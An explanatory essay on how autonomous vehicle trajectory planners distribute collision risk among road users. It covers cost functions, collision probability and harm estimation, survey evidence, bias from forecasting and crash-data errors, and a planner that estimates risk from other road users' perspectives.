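# Ethical distribution of risk in autonomous vehicle trajectory planning

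## How a planned trajectory shares out risk

An autonomous vehicle plans a trajectory (a path with a speed at each moment, usually covering the next few seconds) and replaces it several times a second. Every trajectory carries some chance of a collision, and the people in and around the car do not share that risk equally. In ethical trajectory planning, engineers try to make the software distribute that risk by rules they can state and defend.

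A car is driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If it moves left, a collision with the truck becomes more likely, and because the truck is much heavier, the car's occupants would suffer most of the injury. If it moves right, the occupants are safer but the cyclist is in more danger. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) takes this example from a 2019 article by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who argue that autonomous cars will rarely choose outright who dies but will constantly determine who faces the greater danger. The car could also slow down and let the truck pull ahead, but its occupants' trip would take longer.

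Any position a car takes in its lane divides risk among the people around it. A planner that kept equal clearance on both sides would still do this, probably to the cyclist's disadvantage, since the same contact would injure a cyclist more seriously. This is true even if the programmers never thought about ethics. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, lists other choices of this kind: how much room to leave a pedestrian, whether that room should depend on how the pedestrian behaves, and how closely to follow the vehicle ahead. Human drivers make these choices by habit and instinct. Software repeats them across a whole fleet, so a slight imbalance in risk leads to actual crashes. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, likewise treats the distance a car keeps from others as a decision about fairness that companies have to program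 in advance.

A 2014 Google patent describes almost the same situation as the illustration. A car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it shifts towards the small car. Goodall reads this as an attempt to maximise net safety, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. He points out that over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody would have consented to this transfer of risk. Geisslinger and colleagues interpret the shift as the car minimising its own risk. Both readings fit the manoeuvre, so an observer could not tell from the car's position whether the software was considering everyone's risk or only the car's own.

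Following distance can have a similar effect. A car might keep a longer gap behind vehicles that cause unusually severe damage in a crash. Those vehicles tend to be heavy, so over time a disproportionate share of the car's crashes would be with small, cheap cars, whose owners may well be poorer. Goodall wants developers to justify varying the gap on moral as well as technical grounds, though he does not say it is wrong.

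Regulators have dealt with this problem before in hardware. The European Union prohibited bull bars after studies found that they increased the danger to vulnerable road users, meaning people not protected by a vehicle body. A planner's preferences are harder to see and to ban than a bull bar.

### The planning cycle

Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes software that divides driving into modules. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the road and the objects on it. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning chooses a trajectory, and control converts it into steering, braking and acceleration. The alternative is a single learned system that maps sensor data directly to control commands. Geisslinger decided against that design because an ethical planner's choices must be explainable, and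 it is hard to find out why a single learned system chose one movement over another.

One common planning method is to generate many candidate trajectories and compare them. The candidates end at different distances to the side of a reference path, at different speeds and after different lengths of time. Polynomial curves connect the car's current state to each end state and keep the ride smooth. The planner scores every candidate and passes the best one to the control module. When the car has driven only a fraction of that trajectory, the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

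The score comes from a cost function, usually a weighted sum:

J_total(u) = w₁J₁(u) + w₂J₂(u) + …

Here u is a trajectory, each J measures one undesirable property of it, and each w sets how much that property matters. The planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. One typical term adds up the squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) over the trajectory. Another does the same for the difference between the car's speed and its ideal speed, and a third for the car's distance from the centre of the lane.

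Conventional planners already have safety terms too, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, or the time left before two vehicles would collide if both held their course and speed. These describe how near a collision is. They do not record who would be injured in it. The planner that Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed at the Technical University of Munich adds that information. The final version appeared in 2023, and "the Munich planner" is a convenient name for it. For each candidate trajectory it estimates a separate risk for every road user it has detected, where risk means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm to that person. The cost function then has three parts:

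J_total(u) = J_risk(u) + J_mobility(u) + J_comfort(u)

Mobility covers reaching the destination quickly, and comfort covers quantities such as acceleration and jerk. J_risk contains all the rules for dividing risk between people. In normal driving, the planner weighs the three parts against each other, so it can accept slightly more risk for slightly more speed. If no candidate passes its safety checks, the planner compares the candidates on risk alone.

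How much the weights matter is easiest to see in a second Google patent, from 2015, whose figures Goodall reproduces. A car has stopped behind a truck that blocks its view of the traffic light. It could move into the left lane to see better, at some risk. The patent lists what might go wrong and multiplies each magnitude by a probability:

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
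| A large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car has to give up a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, but the four crash penalties add up to 6.5, while the penalty for the inconvenience of missing a turn is 50. A car with a turn to make would therefore stay where it is for reasons that have little to do with safety. Adding the penalties also counts a point from the pedestrian's row the same as a point from the occupants' rows, so the total doesn't show whose risk it was.

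A car that accepted no risk would never move, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Goodall (2014) explains in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that at 100 kilometres an hour a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. Safe travel would require an accurate forecast of what everyone nearby will do over that period, and no forecast is that good when vehicles drive so close together. For example, some drivers race up to a stationary queue and swing into the turning lane at the last moment. Until they turn, they look exactly like drivers about to cause a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would do so often, which is itself dangerous.

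Formal methods can't eliminate risk either. A planner can calculate every place that other road users could physically reach and avoid them all, but Geisslinger notes that over longer periods these areas grow until the car may have nowhere left to move. Researchers have shrunk the areas by assuming that other people obey traffic rules, but that assumption reintroduces some risk. A moving car therefore exposes everyone around it to some risk, and the planner's designers have to decide how much to accept and for whom.

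### From trolley cases to risk management

Early discussion of these decisions borrowed the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the automotive version, a child is in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, quote the philosopher Geoff Keeling's definition of such cases: the vehicle has exactly two possible actions, the outcome of each is known in advance, each distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither can satisfy all the parties.

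Real driving does not meet the first two conditions. A car at the tunnel could brake while swerving as far as the wall allows, and the child might move just enough to survive. The car would also have to act on estimates. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. A trolley case doesn't help decide whether that car should change lanes, because the outcomes in a trolley case are certain. Geisslinger and colleagues add that trolley cases usually omit how the danger arose, although it may matter morally whether one of the people involved created it.

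In 2014 Goodall had already answered nine arguments that automated vehicles need no ethics. One was that human drivers rarely make ethical decisions. He replied that they often do. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room moves risk from one person to another, which Goodall considers an ethical matter. Another argument was that the car could just obey the law. But traffic law is not nearly specific enough for a computer, and a car that followed it strictly would wait indefinitely behind a fallen branch if going round meant crossing a double yellow line.

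Goodall's 2016 article proposed risk management as the replacement. For each possible action, the car multiplies how bad each outcome would be by how likely it is, adds up the results and compares the totals. Investigators can trace the arithmetic after a crash, and engineers can adjust it. The method also always produces an answer, which a set of strict rules may not. Goodall gives the example of a car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Because this rule ignores probability, a car facing a likely crash with another vehicle might accelerate for a 1% chance of escape, even if braking would make the collision much milder.

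Geisslinger and colleagues turned the proposal into a planning framework in 2021. The calculation runs on every trajectory, including those on which nothing goes wrong, so ethical considerations apply without the planner first having to detect an emergency. Other philosophers had already argued for attention to ordinary traffic. Johannes Himmelreich's examples include approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility and turning left across oncoming vehicles.

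Dilemmas still arise as the limit case in which the probabilities approach one. Geisslinger and colleagues show this by applying their own formula to the trolley problem. They set the probability of collision and the harm to 1 for everyone on the track, so total risk is 1 if the car hits the single person and 5 if it hits the group. Their other two rules, which consider equality and the worst-off person, give a tie. Any positive weight on total risk, however small, therefore makes the car kill the single person. They note that this agrees with most people's intuition. But whoever chose that weight, perhaps with lane positions in mind, also decided who would die in such a case.

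The translation also loses the distinction between killing someone and letting someone die. Many people care about this distinction in the original problem, which is why they would pull a switch but would not push a man onto the track. A planner actively computes all its trajectories and has no preset course to stay on, so Geisslinger and colleagues had to leave the distinction out. Goodall has a different worry, about the limit case in which death is certain. Simple multiplication treats one certain death as equal to a hundred separate 1% chances of death, but societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners than to prevent the same number of anonymous deaths. He suggests letting the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more certain.

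For these reasons, trolley cases are still useful as stress tests. In Goodall's best one, a car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A car designed to minimise injury will always hit the rider with the helmet. Most people would find that unfair, and the case exposes a fault in harm minimisation that might not show up in averages over normal traffic.

Rebecca Davnall has argued that the physics of tyres makes braking in a straight line the least risky response in a trolley-type case, which would remove the need to choose how to distribute risk. Geisslinger and colleagues answer that the argument fails once the obstacles are at different distances from the car. Braking also does not resolve the case of the truck and the cyclist, where there is no emergency.

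A more basic objection concerns who should decide how risk is shared. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues hold that an individual driver faces a moral question ("what shall I do?"), while choosing the values in a fleet's software is a political question ("what shall we do?") that a community should settle according to its own goals. This seems right about the weights in a cost function, because they affect everyone on the road and people will keep disagreeing about them. The engineers' work is still needed, because a community can only choose between ways of sharing risk that somebody has spelled out.

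### What people want from other people's cars

If the choice is left to the market, it may well go against the cyclist. The main evidence comes from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), whose paper *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* appeared in *Science* in 2016. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, with 182 to 451 participants each and 1,928 in all. They recruited US residents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

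In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for how cars should be programmed was 85. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% on average favoured the sacrifice when it would save just one. Participants who imagined a family member in the car beside them approved less of the sacrifice, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

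The same participants answered quite differently when asked about buying a car. Their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to minimise casualties. In another survey, people divided 100 points between types of algorithm. They gave the algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as something to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would like others to drive the car that minimises casualties, but each person has a reason not to drive one themselves.

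The last two surveys suggest that regulation, the usual remedy for such a situation, could backfire. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. Participants' median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one. If autonomous cars are safer than human drivers overall, a rule that put buyers off could cause more deaths by delaying adoption than it prevented through better algorithms.

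These figures need some caution because they are stated intentions about a product that almost nobody could buy in 2015, from a sample that does not represent the US population. The authors themselves describe them as public sentiment at the start of a new issue. More important for trajectory planning, every scenario specified with certainty whether the passenger would die. Moving half a metre towards a truck is a much smaller sacrifice for a passenger, and people may be more willing to agree to it. Krügel and Uhl tested something close to this in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a representative survey in Germany that used an interactive display of traffic situations. Participants accepted some risk to themselves for the benefit of other road users, and Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may lessen when the stakes are risks.

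Other studies have had mixed results. Geisslinger cites one with 580 participants that found self-protective cars more acceptable than casualty-minimising ones. Another had only 40 participants but included uncertain outcomes, and many people in it would have risked their own lives to save others. The German survey is the better guide to trajectory planning because its questions concerned the kind of choice a planner makes, but it too recorded what people said rather than what they paid for.

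Manufacturers therefore still have a commercial reason to build a selfish planner, one that minimises only the risk to the ego vehicle (the car it is driving), because they sell the car to its occupants and not to the cyclist. If they act on this incentive, Geisslinger expects that accidents between trucks and autonomous cars could fall faster than other kinds of accident.

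## Estimating each person's risk

A planner that should protect the cyclist as well as its own occupants first needs a number for the danger she is in. The Munich planner multiplies collision probability by harm at every moment of each candidate trajectory:

R(u, t) = p(u, t) · H(u, t)

Here p is the collision probability at time t on trajectory u, and H is the harm to the road user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same collision has a second H for the car's own occupants, so each pair of road users gets two risks that share one p. These estimates must be quick to compute because 100 candidate trajectories, ten road users and 20 time steps require 20,000 of them per planning cycle, and the planner runs ten cycles a second.

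### Forecasting where people will be

In the Munich planner, p reflects only uncertainty about where other road users will go. Geisslinger forecasts their movements with a neural network called Wale-Net. Its inputs are the road user's positions over the last two seconds or less, the past positions of others nearby, and an image of the road map. For every tenth of a second ahead, the network outputs an expected position and a measure of how far the road user may stray from it in each direction. These outputs define a two-dimensional normal distribution, a bell-shaped spread of probability over the road that peaks at the expected position.

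During training, the network receives a larger penalty the less probability it gave to the place where the road user actually went. A narrow distribution in the wrong place gets a large penalty, while a very wide one always gets some penalty because it gives little probability to any one place. The penalty is lowest when the width of the distributions matches the size of the network's errors, at least for the kinds of traffic in the training data.

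To get the collision probability, the planner places the outline of the ego vehicle where it would be at time t and adds up the probability that lies under it:

p(u, t) ≈ ∫∫ PDF(x, y) dx dy

PDF is the probability density of the other road user's position at each point, and the limits of the integral are the edges of the car. To account for the length of other vehicles, the planner uses three distributions for each one, centred on its middle, front and rear. It counts a collision only where the two shapes overlap. Geisslinger points out that a road user also could not reach certain other positions without a crash, but leaves these out to save computing time.

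The estimated risk can depend strongly on the spread of the forecast. As a simplified example, suppose a car is 2 metres wide and the forecast puts a pedestrian level with it, 3 metres from its nearer side. If the standard deviation of her sideways position is 1 metre, the chance that she is in the car's path is about 0.13%. If it is 1.5 metres, the chance is about 2.2%, which is about 16 times higher.

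Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the Munich harm formula to train a driving agent by trial and error in simulation, but they estimate p differently. Their software first tests whether the outlines of the two road users overlap when both are at their expected positions. It calculates a probability only if they overlap, using the distance between the two relative to the spread of the forecast. This saves a lot of computation, but it assigns a collision probability of exactly zero to the pedestrian 3 metres away and to a cyclist whom the car is expected to miss by 20 centimetres, however uncertain the forecast. A planner that is supposed to weigh half a metre of clearance for one person against half a metre for another needs the Munich version, or something like it.

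### From a collision to an injury

The harm estimate starts from how abruptly a crash would change a person's velocity. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, whose directions of travel differ by the angle α, Geisslinger and colleagues use this formula:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is the speed of the two bodies relative to each other. The fraction gives A's share of that speed, which grows with the mass of B. Both parts follow from the conservation of momentum if the bodies stay together after the impact, because they then move at a common velocity and the lighter body's velocity has to change more to reach it.

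For example, a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) hits a 75 kg pedestrian crossing its path at 1.5 m/s. They meet at a right angle, so the cosine is zero and the relative speed is √(100 + 2.25), or about 10.1 m/s. The pedestrian's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 of that, or about 9.6 m/s, and the car's changes by 75/1,575 of it, or about 0.5 m/s. Her change in velocity is twenty times that of the people in the car, because the car has twenty times her mass.

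A second formula converts the change of velocity into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off near 1. Geisslinger fitted it to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of road crashes. H is the estimated probability that a person suffers a serious or worse injury (MAIS3+). MAIS is the grade of a person's worst injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (beyond treatment).

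Li and Okhrin list the coefficients they used: c₀ is 4.457, c₁ is 0.177, and c_area is 0.244 for an impact on the side and −0.431 for one at the rear. Terms for the side and rear of a vehicle only make sense for people inside one, so this looks like the curve for protected road users. With a frontal impact as the baseline (c_area = 0), it gives these values:

| Change of velocity | Front | Side | Rear |
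|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 10 m/s | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.042 |
| 20 m/s | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 30 m/s | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The first row is wrong, because a crash that changes nobody's velocity injures nobody. Geisslinger acknowledges this but expects it not to matter, reasoning that two objects with no change of velocity are both standing still. But the car's velocity barely changes in the pedestrian example. The curve gives its occupants a harm of 0.012, of which 0.011 is the harm it assigns at zero change of velocity. Two vehicles that brush against each other at nearly the same speed also change velocity very little. The error is small in absolute terms, but it makes a collision with a pedestrian look more dangerous for the car's occupants than it is.

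Geisslinger fitted a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists, on which the same change in velocity produces more harm. The curve for car occupants, who are protected by a bonnet and an airbag, would give a harm of only 0.06 for the pedestrian's 9.6 m/s. Li and Okhrin's list of parameters contains only one set of coefficients. If they applied it to everyone, their agent learned from figures that understate the danger to pedestrians.

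The formula also leaves out the vehicle's shape. If the car in the example weighed 3,000 kg, like a large pickup, the pedestrian's change of velocity would rise only from 9.6 to 9.9 m/s. But a tall front end strikes her torso directly and is more likely to throw her forward into the vehicle's path. Monfort and Mueller (2025), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, therefore use 202 US crashes to estimate injury risk from both impact speed and front-end height. They argue that a risk curve is only valuable if its crash data represent the vehicles now on the road. Other things being equal, an autonomous pickup using the Munich formula would leave a pedestrian about as much room as a small hatchback would, even though the pickup is more dangerous to her.

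Such gaps can be filled because the harm model is a separate part of the planner. The code is public, in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository, so another group could put in a better curve without changing the rules for distributing risk.

### One number for a whole trajectory

The planner now has a risk for each person at each tenth of a second, but it has to compare whole trajectories. It keeps only the highest value:

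R(u) = max over t of p(u, t) · H(u, t)

Adding the values would be a mistake because they mostly describe the same possible collision. If a pedestrian is walking faster than forecast after 1.0 seconds, she will almost certainly still be ahead of the forecast after 1.1 seconds. Suppose p is 1% at each of ten successive steps. Treating the steps as independent chances gives a total of 9.6%, but if all ten figures refer to the same event, the correct total is 1%. Taking the maximum assumes this complete dependence, so it gives the lowest total consistent with the separate figures.

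The maximum does not reflect how long the danger lasts. A car that overtakes a cyclist quickly and a car that stays beside her for three seconds get the same score if their worst moments are equally bad, although she has far more time to wobble in the second case. Similarly, if a trajectory passes close to the same person twice, such as before and after a bend, only the worse encounter counts. Geisslinger accepts that the method neglects independent risks from a single road user. He says this approximation is unavoidable with this network, which describes each moment separately and does not give the probability of a whole path.

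The Munich planner takes the maximum of the product of probability and harm, so you can't tell from the risk figure whether it came from a likely minor harm or an unlikely severe one. For example, a 10% chance of a harm of 0.02 and a 0.4% chance of a harm of 0.5 both give a risk of 0.002. The planner still has this information because it keeps the harm values separately for its maximin rule.

Collisions with different people are another matter. There the planner assumes independence and combines the risks as

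R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)(1 − R₃)…

Three separate risks of 1% then come to 2.97%. The planner combines risks this way only for the ego vehicle, and only when it checks the limit on acceptable risk. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to information asymmetry. The car can list all the collisions it might be part of, but it cannot do the same for a cyclist, who may also be in danger from vehicles the car has not considered. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object more generally that the planner estimates risk only from the ego vehicle's perspective.

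### Value judgements in the harm estimate

Geisslinger and colleagues describe estimating collision probability as mainly a technical task, but they say that harm raises ethical questions. They settle several of these questions before applying any rule for distributing risk.

Geisslinger et al. decline to say whether death is the worst possible outcome or whether a lifelong disability could be worse, but their MAIS3+ threshold treats the two as equal. It also gives the same weight to a serious injury from which someone recovers, and it ignores any injury below grade 3. Two crashes with an equal chance of a MAIS3+ injury therefore get the same harm value, H, even if one is much more likely to kill. Geisslinger et al. justify the threshold by assuming that the probability of a MAIS3+ injury correlates with the overall severity of a crash. This is plausible for crashes of the same type at different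 speeds, but less obvious when comparing a car occupant with a pedestrian, as the planner is meant to do.

Age, sex and measures of quality of life are deliberately left out, partly because ethics committees and the law in many countries oppose their use. But age and sex do help predict injury. Schubert, Babisch and colleagues included both, along with height, in models of pedestrian injury they built from reconstructed German crashes. Their work is meant to inform the development and evaluation of automated driving, where more accurate estimates are useful.

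In a planner, the same accuracy would put robust people at greater risk. If a planner that minimises total harm took age into account, it would move the car towards a young woman to avoid a more fragile older man on the other side of the road. This is the same problem as Goodall's two motorcyclists, with youth in place of the helmet. Without age in the formula, the planner treats both people as average and does not penalise the woman for being robust. But it also underestimates how badly a collision would hurt the man, so he is worse off than he would be with an accurate estimate. Excluding age is defensible, and I think most people would prefer it, but it does not make the estimate neutral between them.

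The planner takes one kind of vulnerability into account, which is whether a person has a vehicle body around them. Ethics committees asked for this distinction, which, unlike age, concerns how someone is travelling rather than who they are. The division is coarse, since it puts pedestrians and cyclists in one class and everyone from small-car drivers to truck drivers in the other.

Vehicles also count as single road users. The car can't detect how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit or what safety equipment they have, so a full minibus and a van with only a driver each get one risk value. Each passenger in the minibus therefore counts for less than a pedestrian. This results from what sensors can measure rather than from an argument about fairness, though some people would welcome it because pedestrians bring less danger to the road.

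### How errors become unfair

An error that affected everyone equally would barely change how risk is distributed. If the planner underestimated every collision probability by half, the car would drive too boldly, but the planner would still rank trajectories by risk in the same order. Unfairness comes from errors that differ between people. Suppose the forecasts are accurate for trucks but too narrow for cyclists. A car between a truck and a cyclist will then move towards the cyclist, even if its cost function gives her risk the same weight as everyone else's. In the earlier example, using a standard deviation of 1 metre where 1.5 was correct removed about 94% of the pedestrian's estimated risk. Reducing the weight on the pedestrian's risk by 94% would have the same effect, but few designers would do that deliberately.

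There are reasons to expect such differences. Wale-Net's design suits vehicles on structured roads, where lanes help predict where a driver will go next. Lanes are much less useful for predicting where a pedestrian will go. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may cross or wait, and a single bell-shaped distribution cannot represent these as two separate possibilities. Either its peak falls on one of them or somewhere in between, where she is unlikely to be, or it spreads out to cover both.

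Recent work has not settled how well the method handles pedestrians. In 2025, Li and Okhrin used Wale-Net to forecast only the paths of vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, their software added random noise to the recorded paths. These forecasts were therefore centred on the paths people actually took, which a car on a real street cannot know in advance. The results show how an agent acts when it has good estimates of the risk to pedestrians and cyclists, but not whether a car could obtain such estimates. Li and Okhrin name proper forecasts for both groups as a next step.

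Geisslinger describes another error, which lowers collision probabilities. A normal distribution extends indefinitely, so it places some of the probability where the road user cannot go, such as inside a wall beside a cyclist. The planner doesn't move this probability back onto the road, so the probabilities of all the places the cyclist could be add up to less than one. If the forecast put her right against the wall, about half of the total would be missing. Geisslinger suggests distributions that stay within the driveable area, which would help most where road users have the least room.

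He is more hopeful about gaps in the training data. A network may report greater uncertainty in situations that were rare in its training data, and he suggests that this could counteract bias against underrepresented groups, presumably because the car would keep further away from them. This works for people beside the car's path, but the effect is reversed for people in it. If the forecast puts a pedestrian in the middle of a 2-metre-wide car's path, a sideways standard deviation of 1 metre gives a 68% chance that she is within the car's width, while 3 metres gives only 26%, because the wider forecast spreads her probability over places the car will not touch. Greater uncertainty would then make people from underrepresented groups appear safer when they are in the car's path. A network can also give a wrong forecast with low uncertainty in a situation that was rare in its training data.

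Crash data introduce a different bias. When Geisslinger fitted the harm curve with separate values for each part of the vehicle, it predicted more harm from a crash on the driver's side than from the same crash on the passenger's side. This happened because every moving car in the data had a driver, while the passenger seat was often empty. A planner using that curve would slightly favor hitting other cars on the passenger's side. Geisslinger removed the difference by making the two sides symmetrical.

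The correction makes the estimates somewhat less accurate. Passenger seats are empty more often than driver's seats, so a crash on the driver's side injures someone more often, and the symmetrical curve ignores this. Without the correction, however, a passenger who is present would bear extra risk because the passenger seats in other cars are often empty. The correction therefore favours equal treatment over accuracy, a choice few people would look for in a regression.

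The same question arises about groups that the data cover badly. Schubert and colleagues used German crashes because they found no current systematic investigation of pedestrian collisions in the United States. Monfort and Mueller had 202 cases, which is not many to divide by speed and vehicle height, let alone by the pedestrian's age or build. A curve fitted to such records will be less reliable for the kinds of people who appear in them less often.

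The planner calculates risk only for road users it has detected. If the car misses a pedestrian, the planner has no forecast, collision probability or harm value for her, and it scores every trajectory as though her part of the road were empty. Geisslinger's risk model does not yet include uncertainty in detection or localisation. He says this is difficult to include because most perception software also consists of neural networks, and it is hard to trace how their errors depend on one another.

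Late detection makes forecasts less reliable. If a child steps out from behind a parked van, Wale-Net has almost no past positions to work with. It can produce a forecast from the first observation, but its estimate of her direction and speed is then little more than a guess, just when the car has the least time to correct it.

Leaving personal traits out of the planner's calculations does much less to prevent unfairness if the detector misses some people more often than others. The harm formula contains no term for age, but a detector that overlooked children more often than adults would still put children at a disadvantage. Higher weights for vulnerable road users would not help, because the planner has no risk estimate to weight for someone it has not detected. Simulations can easily overlook this problem. Li and Okhrin assume a perception module that reports all surrounding road users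 accurately, and they pass their agent only the eight nearest vehicles and up to four pedestrians or cyclists. To find out whether a planner shares risk fairly on a real street, testers would have to measure missed and late detections separately for different groups of people, then run the planner with those errors included.

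## Risk from other road users' point of view

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the ego vehicle's information. Tolksdorf and colleagues (February 2026) argue that a planner should also estimate risk as other road users would perceive it. In their main example, an autonomous vehicle overtakes a slower car, passes through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The autonomous vehicle has measured the gap and planned its own path, so it calculates that the manoeuvre carries little risk. The people in the slower car see a vehicle appear suddenly just ahead of them and may feel in danger.

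Tolksdorf and colleagues give two reasons why the risk of the same collision can differ between the two parties. First, one party may be injured more severely. If the front of one car hits the driver's door of another, the people behind the door are usually hurt more. Second, each party may be more or less certain about the other's movements, depending on how long they have been watching and what they can see. A planner that minimises only the ego vehicle's estimate of the risk may therefore leave the risk from other people's viewpoints unchanged, or even increase it.

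### Egoistic, altruistic and collective costs

Their planner, like the Munich one, combines the probability of a collision with its severity. It does this twice for each other road user o. R(ego←o) is the risk of a collision with o from the ego vehicle's point of view, and R(o←ego) is the risk of the same collision from o's. Three alternative costs use these figures:

Egoistic: J_e = (w/N) · Σ_o Σ_n γ(n) · R(ego←o, n)

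Altruistic: J_a = (w/N) · Σ_o Σ_n γ(n) · R(o←ego, n)

Collective: J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2

N is the number of other road users, n indexes the time steps of the planned trajectory, and γ(n) discounts risk over those steps. The weight w sets how much risk matters compared with the planner's other objectives, such as following a reference path at a reference speed. The planner searches for the sequence of speeds and changes of direction with the lowest total cost, rather than picking from a set of candidate trajectories. It carries out the first step and then searches again.

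These cost functions add up risk over time, whereas the Munich planner uses only the highest value. The total therefore reflects how long a danger lasts, but it is no longer an estimate of how likely someone is to be hurt.

The collective cost gives every road user's risk equal weight, including the ego vehicle's. Because it adds these risks together, a trajectory that puts one person at high risk can still be chosen if it lowers the risk to others enough. It also leaves out collisions between other road users, such as when a driver brakes for the ego vehicle and someone else hits them from behind.

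### Modelling what others expect

To calculate R(o←ego), the planner needs to estimate how o would forecast the ego vehicle's movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues say research on such forecasts is in its infancy, so they improvised one using Wale-Net, the network that the Munich planner uses. They had it forecast the ego vehicle's path as if the ego vehicle were any other road user. They kept the spread of that forecast but centred it on the ego vehicle's actual planned trajectory. They then multiplied the standard deviations by a factor a, which they set by hand to below 1 for low uncertainty, 1 for moderate and above 1 for high.

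Wale-Net often produced physically impossible forecasts, and its forecasts for the first moments were overconfident. Whenever a forecast exceeded an acceleration limit, the team replaced it with one from a simple model that assumes the road user keeps the same speed and rate of turn.

The method assumes that other people expect the ego vehicle to do roughly what it is planning to do. This doesn't fit the blind-spot case, because the driver being overtaken has no expectation about a car she hasn't seen. The factor a is also the same for every road user in a scenario, since varying it individually would have required too many simulations. A driver who can see the ego vehicle is therefore treated as just as uncertain about it as a driver who has it in her blind spot. The simulations compare traffic in which everyone finds the ego vehicle easy to predict with traffic in which everyone finds it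 hard, so they never include the paper's own blind-spot example.

### What the simulations found

Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing motion planners. Of these, 547 take place at a T-junction and 71 involve merging traffic, all designed by hand. The other 65 come from recordings of a US highway. The team ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost, which is unaffected by other people's uncertainty, and three times with each of the other two costs, for a total of 4,781 runs.

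In one T-junction scenario, the ego vehicle had to turn left. With the egoistic cost, it turned before another vehicle reached the junction, but with the altruistic or collective cost, it stopped and let that vehicle pass. In a merging scenario with the collective cost, the ego vehicle accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when their uncertainty about the ego vehicle was low. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

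Compared with the egoistic cost function, the collective one raised the ego vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Averaged over all scenarios, collective risk was equal or lower with the collective function at every level of uncertainty, and the difference was largest when uncertainty was low. The altruistic function did worst overall, exposing the ego vehicle to much more risk and often protecting the others little better than the collective function did.

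This ranking is partly built into the test, because the team measured overall risk with the collective cost, which the collective planner minimises. The size of the trade-off is more informative. The ego vehicle's risk rose a little, and other people's risk fell by more. But these risks are estimates from the planner's own model, and the team's measures do not include collision counts. Four fifths of the scenarios are also T-junctions with the same road layout and number of vehicles, so the overall figures mostly describe behaviour at a single junction.

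The team also measured how far the ego vehicle travelled, here in metres:

| Cost | Others' uncertainty | Merging | T-junction | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | (no effect) | 92.6 | 52.3 | 109.0 |
| Collective | Low | 94.2 | 51.7 | 108.2 |
| Collective | Moderate | 93.8 | 51.8 | 108.9 |
| Collective | High | 91.6 | 52.0 | 109.5 |
| Altruistic | Low | 99.7 | 51.2 | 101.4 |
| Altruistic | Moderate | 94.1 | 47.8 | 107.8 |
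| Altruistic | High | 91.0 | 46.4 | 110.0 |

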